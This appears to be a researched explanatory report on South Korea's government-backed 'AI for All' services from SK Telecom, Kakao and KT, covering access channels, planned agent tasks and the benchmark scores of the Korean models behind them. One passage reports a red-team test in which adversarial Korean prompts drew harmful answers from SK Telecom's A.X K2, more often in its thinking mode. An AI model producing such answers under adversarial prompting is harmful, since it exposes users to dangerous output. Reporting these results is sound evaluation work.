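A phone call suits a short question or a single request. It works less well for a list of ten benefits with different conditions, because the caller has to remember what the AI said. Text messages partly solve this, since the answer stays on the phone. The planned chatbot is also meant to analyse documents and images (서, 2026, *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*), but a caller cannot show it a letter or a photograph. People who rely on the phone line will therefore probably be able to do less with the service than people who use the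 app.

최 and 윤 did not give the phone number, the cost of a call or text, or the rules for customers of other phone companies. SK Telecom had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June, so a phone line open only to its own customers would leave out more than half the population. The programme aims to reach everyone, so such a restriction is unlikely. Charges are a more realistic worry, because the call may cost money even if the AI is free.

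SK Telecom has chosen eight subject areas for its service, including public services, health, care and education, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT, '모두의 AI' 컨소시엄 출범…의료·돌봄·교육 등 8개 특화 서비스 개발*. It also plans to help job seekers and small businesses.

### What happens to SK Telecom's existing assistant

A.dot All will replace SK Telecom's existing assistant, A. (pronounced "A-dot"), which has more than 10 million monthly users. The company plans to rebuild A. under the new name and drop its streaming service and its chatbot based on foreign models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*.

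Nam did not give a reason for dropping the foreign-model chatbot, but the change fits SK Telecom's plans for AI for All. The programme's rules allow some use of foreign models, but Kim Ji-hoon said in September that SK Telecom would first see whether it could use only domestic ones. People who used A. mainly to reach a foreign model will no longer be able to do so there, although they can still use the foreign companies' own free versions.

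The future of A.'s other functions, such as A. Note and AI Message, is less clear. A. Note produces minutes of meetings. SK Telecom moved it from beta to full release on 29 June and kept it free (서, 2026, *SKT '에이닷 노트' 베타 1년 만에 정식 출시*). AI Message goes through a user's texts about bookings, parcels and card payments so that the user does not have to read each one in full (박, 2026, *"문자도 AI가 읽어준다"...SKT 'AI메시지' 이렇게 써보세요*). Nam named neither among the functions that will end, which suggests they will continue but does not guarantee it.

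Rebuilding an existing assistant gives SK Telecom a large audience on the first day but makes it harder to show people something new. At the September briefing, Bae Kyung-hoon warned the operators that people could be very disappointed if the services seemed much like those telecom and platform companies already offered, as 김 (2026), in *[현장] '모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은*, reported. The warning applies most directly to A.dot All. If SK Telecom moves A.'s users over automatically, its early user numbers will be weak evidence that people chose the new service.

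### Dr. TalkTalk: a web service inside KakaoTalk

People will open Dr. TalkTalk from the friends tab or the chat list in KakaoTalk. In an early version that Kakao showed at its developer conference on 14 October, choosing the 모두의 AI channel from the chat list was expected to open the service's own screen, according to iNews24. The screen shows suggested questions on subjects such as welfare benefits and local festivals. Users can ask which benefits might suit them, then add where they live and describe their situation. In the finished service, they will talk to a character called Boksimi.

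The suggested questions are a small but useful feature. Many people who do not use AI could already have tried it without installing anything, so their difficulty may be that they do not know what to ask. Kakao says it wants the service to work for people who find AI unfamiliar.

Kim Se-woong of Kakao told 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스"*, that when a task takes time, a KakaoTalk notification or a text message would guide the user through the remaining steps. Kakao intends to put the service on KakaoTalk's main screens after the trial stage.

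People open Dr. TalkTalk in the messenger, but its screens are web pages, separate from the agent platform behind them. Kim's main reason for this design was that it made the service easy to attach to KakaoTalk, as 김 reported in October. The same pages can also open on a PC or inside another company's service. A web page's owner can also change it without asking millions of people to update an app.

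This design means Dr. TalkTalk does not technically need KakaoTalk. However, people without the messenger would need another way to sign in to use it, and 김 did not describe one.

### LG phones services and appliances

Kakao's partnership with LG is supposed to add more ways to reach Kakao's service, including a light AI phone service that LG Uplus plans for this year. Kim Se-woong described KakaoTalk and the phone as the service's two entry points, neither of which would require a new app. The phone service would compete directly with SK Telecom's phone line.

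LG Electronics is to provide access through home appliances. *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색* (서, 2026) described the company's role in general terms, without naming an appliance or a date. Only appliances with a microphone or a suitable screen could provide this access. When the ministry confirmed the launch on 2 December, 김 mentioned only KakaoTalk as the way into Dr. TalkTalk, so it is safest to expect the phone service and appliances later.

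KakaoTalk users may also have trouble telling Dr. TalkTalk from the other AI in the messenger. KakaoTalk already has ChatGPT, through a partnership with OpenAI, and Kanana in KakaoTalk, an assistant that offers help during conversations without being asked. Kakao plans a limited test in December of a third service, Kanana Space, in which a lion character called Ryan answers spoken questions (정, 2026, *[IT돋보기] 카톡에 말하면 라이언 AI가 대답⋯12월 제한적으로 시범 운영*). None of these is part of AI for All, so the programme's rules on free use and domestic models do not cover them. The joint brand on Dr. TalkTalk's screen should help people tell the difference.

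Kakao launched a separate AI app called Kanana as a beta last year, then announced in September that it would close the app and its PC version on 15 October, according to 박 (2026), in *카카오, '카나나' 앱·PC 서비스 10월 15일 종료*.

### EeumCube: AI inside other websites

KT is building a separate app and website for EeumCube, but it does not expect them to attract enough people on their own. *"앱 설치 없이 포털·쇼핑서 바로 쓴다"…KT, 대국민 AI '이음' 승부수* (이, 2026) reported that the company thought general search and conversation would not win over users who were used to ChatGPT. KT's "Eeum Inside" therefore puts the AI into services people already visit.

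KT gives each partner a software development kit, ready-made code that the partner adds to its site or app. The code puts a bubble-shaped button on the partner's page that opens the AI there. The first partners include the web portal Daum, the price-comparison site Danawa, the fashion shop Musinsa and the property site Zigbang. KT also plans to put the AI on Genie TV, its television service.

KT's standard example is someone looking for a window air conditioner on Danawa. The person searches as usual and presses the button. The AI asks about the room and the window, then compares the price, power consumption and main functions of models that are on sale. With an ordinary chatbot, the shopper would have to check on a shopping site whether the recommended product and its price were real.

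To make this work, KT wants to connect the AI to partners' product databases as well as to the usual software interfaces. The connection is also meant to work in the other direction, letting people call up a partner's service from the EeumCube app. On Zigbang, the AI could alert users to a new listing or sale price for an apartment they had been watching. On Daum, it could add information related to a user's search from the portal's finance pages, mail and online communities.

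The weakness of the approach is that KT needs each partner to do some of the work, and in mid-October it was still connecting Danawa, Musinsa and Zigbang. An AI inside a shop will also probably compare only what that shop sells, so its advice may be narrower than a general chatbot's, even if its prices are more accurate.

KT's partners together have more than 60 million "points of contact". That is more than South Korea's population, so the figure must count some people more than once. It measures the reach of the partners' services, not use of KT's AI service.

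KT plans to give the EeumCube app and website one tab for personal matters and another for public services, where the AI would suggest benefits based on a person's age, region and stage of life. If the government has not opened the necessary connection, the user will have to go to Government24 or another existing site to apply.

KT also wants the AI to remember a user's interests and earlier conversations. The service will start with Daum accounts, and KT is working on linking them with partners' accounts so that people do not have to log in separately each time (박, 2026, *"말 한마디면 알아서 척척"…KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출격*). Until the accounts are linked, the promise of the same AI everywhere will be hard to keep, because the AI may not recognise a Zigbang user as the person who spoke to it on Daum.

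### The services compared

The table includes entry points that the operators have planned but may not open on 15 December.

| | A.dot All | Dr. TalkTalk | EeumCube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Phone calls, text messages, app and website | KakaoTalk; LG Uplus phone service and LG appliances planned | App, website, Daum, partner sites and Genie TV |
| Need for an app | None for calls and texts | No new app, but KakaoTalk for the main route | None on the web, partner sites or television |
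| Main audience | Existing A. users, and older people who find apps difficult | KakaoTalk users, including people new to AI | People who are already searching, shopping or looking for a home |
| Special subjects | Public services, health, care, education, jobs and small businesses | Public services, jobs, finance, health and everyday care | Shopping, property, public benefits, education and finance; farming and starting a business later |

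Most people with a smartphone will choose a service based on convenience. They can open Dr. TalkTalk between messages or press the EeumCube button while shopping, and they can use all three services if they want. People who cannot easily use a smartphone have fewer options.

### Access for people who find apps hard to use

A.dot All looks like the best choice for many older people because they know how to make a phone call and don't have to learn a menu or read small print. They need to know the number and trust the voice that answers, so publicity outside the internet will matter. Many older people also know KakaoTalk, but to use Dr. TalkTalk they must find the right channel and, unless they use the phone service, read and type. Television may help those who have Genie TV, though KT has not explained in detail how people would ask questions with a remote control or by voice.

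A caller without a smartphone might be able to ask the AI about a certificate but not obtain it. SK Telecom plans to issue certificates by connecting A.dot All with Government24 and PASS, an identity-checking service that people normally use through a smartphone app. SK Telecom could offer callers another identity check, but 최 and 윤 did not describe one.

At the September briefing, KT's chief executive, Park Yoon-young, promised that the company would go beyond online services and visit people in person so that nobody was left out. Park called this the "AI last mile". For someone who has never used AI, an hour with a patient helper could be more useful than another way to access the services. Park did not give locations, staff numbers or a starting date.

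Reporters have written much less about disabled people, users of basic phones and foreign residents. 최 and 윤, 서 and 김 all compared the services without discussing any of these groups. The operators may have made arrangements that these reporters did not cover, so what follows is mostly inferred from the design of the channels.

The range of channels should help people with disabilities. A blind person could speak to A.dot All, and a deaf person could text it or type to Dr. TalkTalk. The web pages and the EeumCube button will work for blind users only if the companies make them compatible with screen readers, programs that read a screen aloud. On partner sites, the partner must also make the rest of the page accessible for the button to be of much use. The phone AI may misunderstand people with speech impairments, and the only good way to find out would be to test it with them.

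A.dot All should work for people with basic phones, since any phone can make a call and most can send a text. The main ways to reach Dr. TalkTalk and EeumCube require a smartphone, a computer or a television. LG Uplus's phone service could become a second option if it accepts calls from basic phones.

It is unclear whether the programme includes foreign residents. Korean officials and reporters usually call the intended users 국민, which normally means nationals, while some English reports speak of residents. Newcomers may also face a language problem. The operators advertise their understanding of Korean and of Korean institutions, but a newcomer who needs help with those institutions may not yet speak Korean well enough to ask for it. A language model can often answer in several languages, but a foreign resident would also need instructions, identity checks and application forms they could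 understand.

People with no account at an operator face different obstacles in each service. They would need KakaoTalk to use Dr. TalkTalk, at least at first, and a Daum account to use EeumCube, although KT says it wants to reuse existing accounts rather than make people create complicated new ones. A.dot All could be the easiest to try if SK Telecom lets anyone call without registering. Even then, a service must identify the caller to remember their circumstances or file an application, so people who avoid accounts will probably be limited to general questions.

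## What can the agents do, and what will work at launch?

The operators are planning agents that can book a table, issue a certificate, look out for a new home and apply for a benefit. Only some of this will be ready on 15 December. 최 and 윤 reported on 26 November that the services would start mainly as general-purpose chatbots, with specialised agents to follow from 2027, because worries about the side effects of agents were growing. In August, SK Telecom was already planning to start with a general-purpose chatbot and add specialised agents later, according to The Korea Times' *SKT joins government's 'AI for All' initiative to expand public access* (2026).

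### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday evening. An agent would typically go through five steps.

1. Understand the request. The model turns the sentence into details that software can use, such as the day and the number of people. It should also notice that the user hasn't given an exact time or a part of town, and ask.
2. Choose a tool. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a restaurant search, a booking system or a phone call. The model picks one from a list and fills in the details it needs.
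3. Confirm identity and permission. A restaurant may need only a name and a phone number, but a government office needs proof of who the user is.
4. Act. The software sends the booking, makes the call or submits the form.
5. Report back. The agent tells the user what it did, or what it could not do.

A longer task repeats some of these steps. SK Telecom's existing assistant, A., has worked in a similar way since August 2025, when the company added an "agentic workflow". The assistant sets a goal, makes a plan and carries out the tasks in order, using outside tools where it can, according to Financial News' *SKT 'A.Dot 4.0' Understands Even the Hidden Intentions of Users* (2025). SK Telecom therefore has some experience with agents, though acting on a government system is harder than acting inside its own app.

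Small error rates add up over several steps. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the whole task would succeed only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). This helps explain why a company with a good chatbot may still not have a dependable agent.

### APIs and the Model Context Protocol

Most tools work through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A booking company's API might accept a restaurant, a date, a time and a number of people, then return a confirmation or a refusal. This is fast and precise, but the agent can make only the requests that the API's owner supports. For example, it can't ask about parking if the API has no field for that question.

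Companies and ministries design their APIs differently, so developers have often had to write a separate connection for each one. The government is preparing 46 public AI services. If each of the three operators built its own connection to every service, they would need 138 connections in total. With a common standard, each operator and each service would adapt its system only once, for a total of 49 adaptations.

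The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard of this kind, which the American AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The owner of a service sets up a small program called an MCP server, which gives any compatible AI application a list of tools, describing in ordinary language what each one does and what information it requires. The model chooses a tool from the descriptions, and the server carries out the request, often by calling an existing API, and returns the result. MCP makes tools easier to connect but doesn't guarantee that they are reliable or safe.

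### Kakao's PlayMCP and agent marketplace

PlayMCP is Kakao's open platform where outside developers can test their agents. Kakao plans to connect PlayMCP to its agent marketplace. Developers and start-ups would register agents in the marketplace, and users would choose the ones they needed, as in an app store, 김 reported in October. Kakao and LG would then not have to develop every function themselves.

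Kakao is also preparing checks to stop outside agents from taking personal data without permission or harming users. Inspecting an agent once, before it enters the marketplace, would probably not be enough, because an agent that runs on its developer's computers can change afterwards. Kakao will also have to decide which agent to put first when several offer the same task. The order could matter a great deal to small developers, since few users will compare many agents before choosing one.

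The other operators may open up in similar ways. KT also wants its service to become a marketplace, as Nam reported in September. NIPA intends to open the AI for All platform to outside companies that develop and run agents. If all three operators accepted the same kind of connection, a developer could build an agent once and offer it in every service. Otherwise, a small company may have to pick one operator, most likely the one with the most users.

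### Phoning a restaurant

The most distinctive planned function is SK Telecom's phone-call agent. At the October seminar, the company's Yoon Hyun-sang explained how it should work. When the user asks for a restaurant booking, the AI finds suitable places for the user to choose from. It then calls the chosen restaurant from the user's own number, tells the owner that it is an AI agent acting for the user, and checks the time and the number of people.

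The agent can also ask whether the restaurant has parking, has a separate room or allows dogs. Yoon said that SK Telecom could connect to booking companies through APIs, but that those companies support only a limited range of requests. A phone call also reaches restaurants that are not on any booking platform, such as small ones that may never pay for a booking system.

However, a booking made by phone is less certain than one made through an API, which returns the details in a fixed format. A restaurant owner may write the booking in a notebook after a noisy conversation, so the agent could reduce mistakes by repeating the details before it hangs up. If the restaurant is full at 7:00 but has a table at 7:30, the agent must either know that the user is flexible or end the call and ask.

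Calling from the user's number lets the restaurant ring the customer back, and probably makes owners more willing to answer. It may also limit the function to SK Telecom's own customers, at least at first. SK Telecom is preparing to let customers of other phone companies call its AI, as 김 reported on 30 September, but making calls that show those customers' numbers is a separate problem.

The calls also burden the people who answer them. An agent that phoned ten restaurants to find one table would save its user half an hour but take up the time of nine owners who gained nothing, perhaps at their busiest hour. Yoon describes the user choosing a restaurant before the AI calls, which should limit the number of calls.

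SK Telecom also wants the agent to call shops and government offices, and to make personal calls, such as telling the user's family that the user will be home late or asking whether they need anything. As of mid-October, the company was still developing the phone-call agent and other functions that act for users, and was examining problems with identity checks, security and payment.

### Issuing a certificate

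Koreans need official certificates for many purposes, such as applying for a loan or a job. One of the most common is the resident registration transcript, which lists the people registered at an address. SK Telecom is developing a function that would issue 83 kinds of certificate by connecting its service to Government24 and PASS. The company wants people to be able to use the function by phone or text message, according to Kim (2026) in *KTCorporation Selected as "AI for Everyone" Provider*, which is about SK Telecom despite its headline.

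All three big telecom companies offer PASS, and its app had 36 million subscribers by May 2024, according to LG's *PASS 모바일신분증 가입자, 1천만명 돌파* (2024). A telecom company knows whose name a phone is registered in, so it can help confirm that the person holding the phone is its owner. People can already use PASS to log in to Government24 and to Hometax, the tax service's website, according to SK텔레콤's description of the app in Apple's App Store, *인증을 넘어 일상으로 PASS*.

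The task would probably run as follows. The user asks for a certificate, and the agent works out which type and version they need. The user confirms their identity through PASS. Government24 then produces the document from official records, and the agent delivers it or explains where to find it.

The language model only selects and requests the certificate and does not write it, so it cannot invent an address or a family member. It could still request the wrong version. For instance, a resident registration transcript can include or omit past addresses, and a bank may reject one that omits them. But the user can usually see the mistake and ask again, so certificates are a much safer first task for an agent than payments.

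SK Telecom also has less to build here, because PASS users can already get government electronic documents in the app. The new part is asking for them in conversation. Certificates therefore seem to be among the functions most likely to work early, although 최 and 윤 gave no date for them.

People can join PASS only with a phone registered in their own name, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent. An older person who uses a phone registered to a son or daughter would need another way to prove who they are.

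Kakao's service is supposed to go further by finding the right public service, checking the user's identity, and issuing and submitting the documents in one process. Kim Se-woong of Kakao told 김 in September that the company wanted to go beyond guidance and continue until the user received the document or scholarship. This is more useful than a certificate alone, but it works only if the receiving office or university can accept the document electronically.

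### Arranging a medical appointment

SK Telecom plans to combine several partners' services for medical appointments. Goodoc would help users find a clinic and check how many people are waiting, and Tmap would give directions, 김 reported from the 4 September briefing. The company also wants to support hospital bookings and offer medical information tailored to a user's health records.

Someone who takes medicine for high blood pressure, for example, might ask for a doctor near work on Thursday evening. The agent could find clinics that open late, phone those that don't post their waiting numbers online, and book one. It might use the person's health records to suggest the right kind of clinic or remind them to mention the medicine. This is a guess at how the parts could fit together, because 최 and 윤 did not specify which records the service would use or how.

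Booking an appointment hardly requires health records, since a clinic needs to know who is coming, when, and roughly why. The records matter more for providing medical information, where mistakes are also more serious because false reassurance about a symptom could delay urgent treatment. SK Telecom could release booking first and add the records later.

Kakao also plans a medical agent with Seoul National University Hospital and the medical AI company Lunit. It aims to offer its specialist agents in earnest from 2027.

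All three consortia showed their prototypes on video at the September briefing. The videos show what the consortia intend to offer, but they are weak evidence that the products work reliably, because each consortium could have chosen its best attempt.

### Housing, job and vehicle alerts

For some tasks, the user tells the agent what to look for, and it keeps checking. KT, for example, plans to offer alerts about apartment listings and sale prices on Zigbang.

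SK Telecom is developing a similar function for job seekers. Users give a CV and some job advertisements to the AI, which then recommends new vacancies as they appear. The company also wants the AI to suggest other kinds of work that would suit their CV.

Alerts are fairly safe, because a user can ignore a bad one. But a person who never hears about a suitable flat will not know that the agent failed. User complaints would therefore reveal only some of the failures, and the operators would have to test the alerts against complete listings.

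In KT's October video, the AI reminded a self-employed delivery worker that a vehicle inspection was due, found a nearby inspection centre, helped to book an appointment and added it to the calendar. KT plans for the December release to include personalised alerts based on earlier conversations, but 김 did not report whether booking would be ready too.

### Tax advice and filing

Public tax advice is to come mainly from the National Tax Service. Its AI advice system is one of ten projects for everyday life that the science ministry began with other ministries in June. The system will give taxpayers personalised advice by phone and chatbot, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026). In August the Ministry of the Interior and Safety described tax advice in which AI would analyse a question and explain the conditions for deductions, the filing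 deadline and possible tax relief, as 박 reported in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입* (2026).

How much the AI helps with taxes depends on whether it can use the taxpayer's own records. Without them, a chatbot can tell a freelancer which expenses are generally deductible, but it needs the freelancer's income and the tax they have already paid to calculate how much they owe.

Filing a tax return is a further step, because the return is a formal declaration and an error may lead to a penalty. An agent should show the user every figure before it submits anything. PASS could handle the Hometax log-in, but the agent would also need permission to fill in and send the return. Kakao plans a specialist tax agent and has a tax technology company, Jobis & Villains, among its partners. Its specialist agents are mostly planned for 2027, so people should not count on AI for All to file their tax returns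 this year.

### Benefit notices

Each part of the public-service agent's job needs more access than the one before. A chatbot with good search can find a benefit. Notifying the right people without being asked requires some information about them. Checking eligibility properly often requires official records of income or household members, and applying requires a way to send information into a government system.

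KT plans to use details such as a person's age and region, which can narrow a long list of benefits but often can't confirm that someone qualifies. An agent should therefore be cautious about telling people they are ineligible. If it is wrong, they may never apply and so miss out on the money, whereas an unsuccessful application only wastes some time.

Connecting to government systems seems to be the main obstacle. In September, SK Telecom was discussing access to public APIs with the interior ministry and the Ministry of Health and Welfare. On 26 November, less than three weeks before the launch, 최 and 윤 reported that the science ministry was still pursuing talks with other ministries about connecting public data. The operators may have some connections ready, but they are unlikely to be able to file applications for a wide range of benefits on the first day.

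The interior ministry is also developing its own assistant. It plans to combine Government24, the existing Citizen Secretary notification service and a benefit-alert service into one "AI Citizen Secretary" from 2027. In July, Kim and Han reported that AI for All's public-service agent would work with Citizen Secretary to issue certificates, book public facilities, recommend scholarships and handle welfare applications.

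The new assistant could work well if it does the official work in the background and all three operators can connect to it. If it becomes a separate product with its own screen, citizens will have four assistants for the same benefits, and the government will compete with the companies it supports.

### The 46 public AI services

The science and interior ministries plan to introduce 46 public AI services with 27 public bodies, including central ministries and local governments. They expect to introduce 31 in 2026 and the other 15 in 2027, according to *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (김, 2026). The planned services include personalised health management, tax advice, patent searches, the detection of children and teenagers in crisis, and electronic certificates. The plan is for people to use them in the apps and messengers they already have.

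At least two of these, tax advice and child protection, also appear among the ten projects from June, so the two programmes probably overlap. The other June projects include:

- a guide to food prices that recommends nearby places to buy and cheaper substitute ingredients
- commentary on heritage sites
- help with starting and running a small business
- a response to voice phishing, in which criminals trick people over the phone

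Some of these projects do things a citizen wouldn't ask a chatbot to do. Part of the child-protection project, for example, automatically collects and analyses sexual exploitation material online, and its main users will presumably be investigators and support workers. The total of 46 is therefore a poor guide to how many new functions people will find in A.dot All or Dr. TalkTalk.

The three services might not offer all 31 public functions on 15 December, because a ministry can open an AI service on its own website this year and connect it to AI for All later. Bae Kyung-hoon told the Cabinet on 1 December that the public services would be added to AI for All gradually (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). NIPA also plans to connect the results of earlier public AI projects.

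The interior ministry controls much of what the agents need. According to the OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, it oversees digital change across the government under the Electronic Government Act, designs AI policy for the public sector and leads work on AI infrastructure that all public bodies can share. The science ministry can choose operators and lend them processors, but it cannot by itself open another ministry's records or application systems.

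The interior ministry's August plan includes disaster and safety information in 22 languages. This would help foreign residents, whom the operators have said little about, if the three services connected to it.

### What to expect on 15 December

The table sorts the main functions by the dates the operators and the government have given. The last column includes some functions that the companies have shown in a video or on an example screen, and others that they have only described.

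| | Due on 15 December | Planned for 2027 | No firm date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Chatbot with search; public-service assistant; some agents that carry out tasks | Specialised agents | Calls to restaurants, clinics, offices and family; 83 certificates; medical bookings with health records; job alerts |
| Kakao | Chatbot; basic agent functions | Specialist agents in fields such as finance | Issuing and submitting documents in one process; marketplace for outside agents |
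| KT | Chatbot; personalised alerts; image and 3D generation | Specialised agents | Booking a vehicle inspection; help with farming and starting a business |
| Government | Some public AI services, to be added gradually | KTX train booking; an agent for public benefits; 15 more public AI services; AI Citizen Secretary | None |

KT's 3D function uses technology from NC AI. In KT's example, a user turns a character into a 3D model and then sees related products. This function can be ready before benefit applications because KT and NC AI can finish it without waiting for a ministry.

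SK Telecom's promise of "some" agents is the vaguest entry in the table. The company told 김 in September that its December release would include them alongside the chatbot and the public-service assistant, but he did not report which ones. They might include phone calls. Kakao's description of its agent functions as "basic" is nearly as vague.

The plans for benefits are also less consistent than they appear in the table. The tender required a public-service agent by December, but NIPA lists guidance on public benefits among the specialised agents it will add in 2027, along with booking for the KTX high-speed railway. Most likely, the first version will find and explain benefits, and perhaps handle a few applications, and a more capable agent will follow next year.

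Bae expects AI for All to be complete by the end of 2027, but he told the Cabinet that the launch version would already be of a very high standard compared with foreign services. According to 송, the testers at that point were people involved in the service. They could find many faults, but they already know what it can do and how to phrase a request, so their experience is weak evidence of how a first-time user will manage.

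On launch day, asking each service for a resident registration transcript will be a simple way to test whether it works as an agent. A working agent will verify the user's identity and deliver the document, while a chatbot will explain how to get it or link to Government24.

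## How good are the Korean models behind the services?

The best Korean models are strong in Korean and in mathematics. SK Telecom's main model, which has the most detailed published scores, falls well behind foreign models on some longer tasks that involve searching the web or operating a computer, which are skills that agents depend on.

### The national foundation model project

Several of the models come from the sovereign foundation model project, which the government launched in June 2025. That August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and promised them a combined 200 billion won in support, according to the Korea Times report *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. The ministry turned down KT and Kakao. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government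 questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

Naver was eliminated in January 2026 over the independence of its data, and NC AI was also out before the second evaluation. Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined through an additional call, but the ministry eliminated it on 18 August (정, 2026, *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain.

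Motif's elimination was controversial because its model had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Motif 3 scored 47, ahead of Upstage's model at 37, SK Telecom's at 35 and LG's at 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the index counted for only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points. Outside experts' scores counted for 35, users' scores for 25, and a National Information Society Agency test covering Korean, safety and five other areas for 15 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

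Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had shown world-class technology but rated somewhat lower for usability. Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation, so the ministry did not take into account suspicions that developers had tuned models to the published tests (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

The users' ratings suggest that general rankings may be a poor guide to how well a model serves the public. LG's model came last of the four on the index, yet a panel of 185 members of the public rated it highest, at 7.6 out of 10 against an average of 7.03. The differences were small, and one panel is not conclusive evidence. But a general index gives a lot of weight to skills such as programming and advanced science, whereas someone asking about a housing benefit needs a model that can interpret an imprecise question in Korean, give correct information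 about the institutions involved and, if it is running an agent, complete the application.

The government has since lowered its expectations for the project. In early October Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly that the aim was to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, which anyone can download and run (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, then start a separate 4.7 trillion won programme in March to develop a model comparable to the world's best.

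Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the two programmes can coexist, because companies and public bodies would probably switch to the frontier model if it succeeded. Bae answers that many uses need a model suited to their cost, speed and security requirements, not the largest one available. Both views suggest that AI for All's operators should make their models easy to replace.

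### Which models each service uses

According to Nam's report when the ministry chose the operators, A.dot All will mainly use SK Telecom's A.X K2, along with Upstage's Solar Open 2, Motif 3 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. EeumCube will mainly use KT's own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, along with Upstage's Solar Pro 4 and Motif 3. Dr. TalkTalk will use Kakao's Kanana and LG's EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0. Two of the three services will use Motif 3 even though the government dropped it from the national project.

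The table gives the specifications of the four models in the second evaluation, as listed in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026). Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. All four models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token. The total number of parameters roughly indicates how much a model can store, while the number of active parameters has more effect on how much computing each token requires.

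| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Released | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | 31 July 2026 | Free to use, change and sell |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | By 31 July 2026 | Free to use, change and sell |
| Motif 3 Beta | 314 billion | 13 billion | By 31 July 2026 | Commercial use needs Motif's written permission |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 22 July 2026 | Commercial use allowed; adapted models must carry the Solar name |

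All four are open-weight models. Upstage planned to offer Solar Pro 4, its commercial model, through an API from 6 August, according to 이 (2026) in *업스테이지, 하반기 AI 모델 2연타…상용 시장 공략 속도*.

The Kanana family of models includes kanana-2-30b-a3b, which Kakao published this year. Its name indicates about 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. If Dr. TalkTalk uses a model of that size, the service could answer simple questions with little computing power and leave harder ones to K-EXAONE 2.0, which activates about twelve times as many parameters.

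Larger models need more processors to run. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, said that some recent models need 16 Nvidia B200 processors, while Solar Open 2 can run on two (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현*). The operators have to share a limited supply of processors, so a slightly weaker model that can serve more people at once may be the better choice for many requests.

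### Scores in Korean and reasoning

SK Telecom compared A.X K2 with six foreign open-weight models in its *A.X K2 Technical Report*, published in August 2026. The table shows A.X K2's score beside the best foreign score on each test. Scores are percentages except for GDPval, which uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks competitors by their results against each other.

| Test | What it measures | A.X K2 | Best foreign score |
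|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | Knowledge for Korean professional licences | 80.5 | 78.8 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| CLIcK | Korean language and culture | 91.6 | 89.6 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| KoBALT | Finer points of Korean grammar and meaning | 73.0 | 75.3 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 97.1 | 96.7 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.6 | 91.1 (Kimi-K2.6) |
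| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many subjects | 27.8 | 35.9 (Kimi-K2.6) |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Helping a simulated customer with a phone problem | 98.0 | 97.7 (GLM-5.1) |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Simulated customer service at a bank | 13.0 | 22.9 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks with typed computer commands | 36.0 | 65.9 (Kimi-K2.6) |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online, with at most ten searches | 9.3 | 29.1 (GLM-5.1) |
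| GDPval | Producing realistic office work | 1031 | 1257 (GLM-5.1) |

A.X K2 leads by only about two points on two of the three Korean tests and trails on the third. The foreign models in the table are all Chinese, and a Korean company could download any of them. Skill in Korean is therefore a weaker reason to prefer a domestic model than it may seem, though the government has other reasons for wanting one.

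These scores also come from A.X K2's "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. An operator that offers unlimited free use has a good reason to choose the faster non-thinking mode for simple questions, so everyday answers may not be as good as the table suggests. The model was also more likely to give harmful answers in thinking mode. When SK Telecom tried 224 Korean prompts designed to draw out such answers, 33.9 per cent succeeded in thinking mode, compared with 12.1 per cent in non-thinking mode.

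In Upstage's own tests, Solar Open 2 had a higher average score in Korean than two paid American models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026), dated 22 July, gives Solar Open 2 an average of 85.4 on nine Korean tests, compared with 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and 69.6 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests cover subjects such as culture, mathematics, law, medicine and finance.

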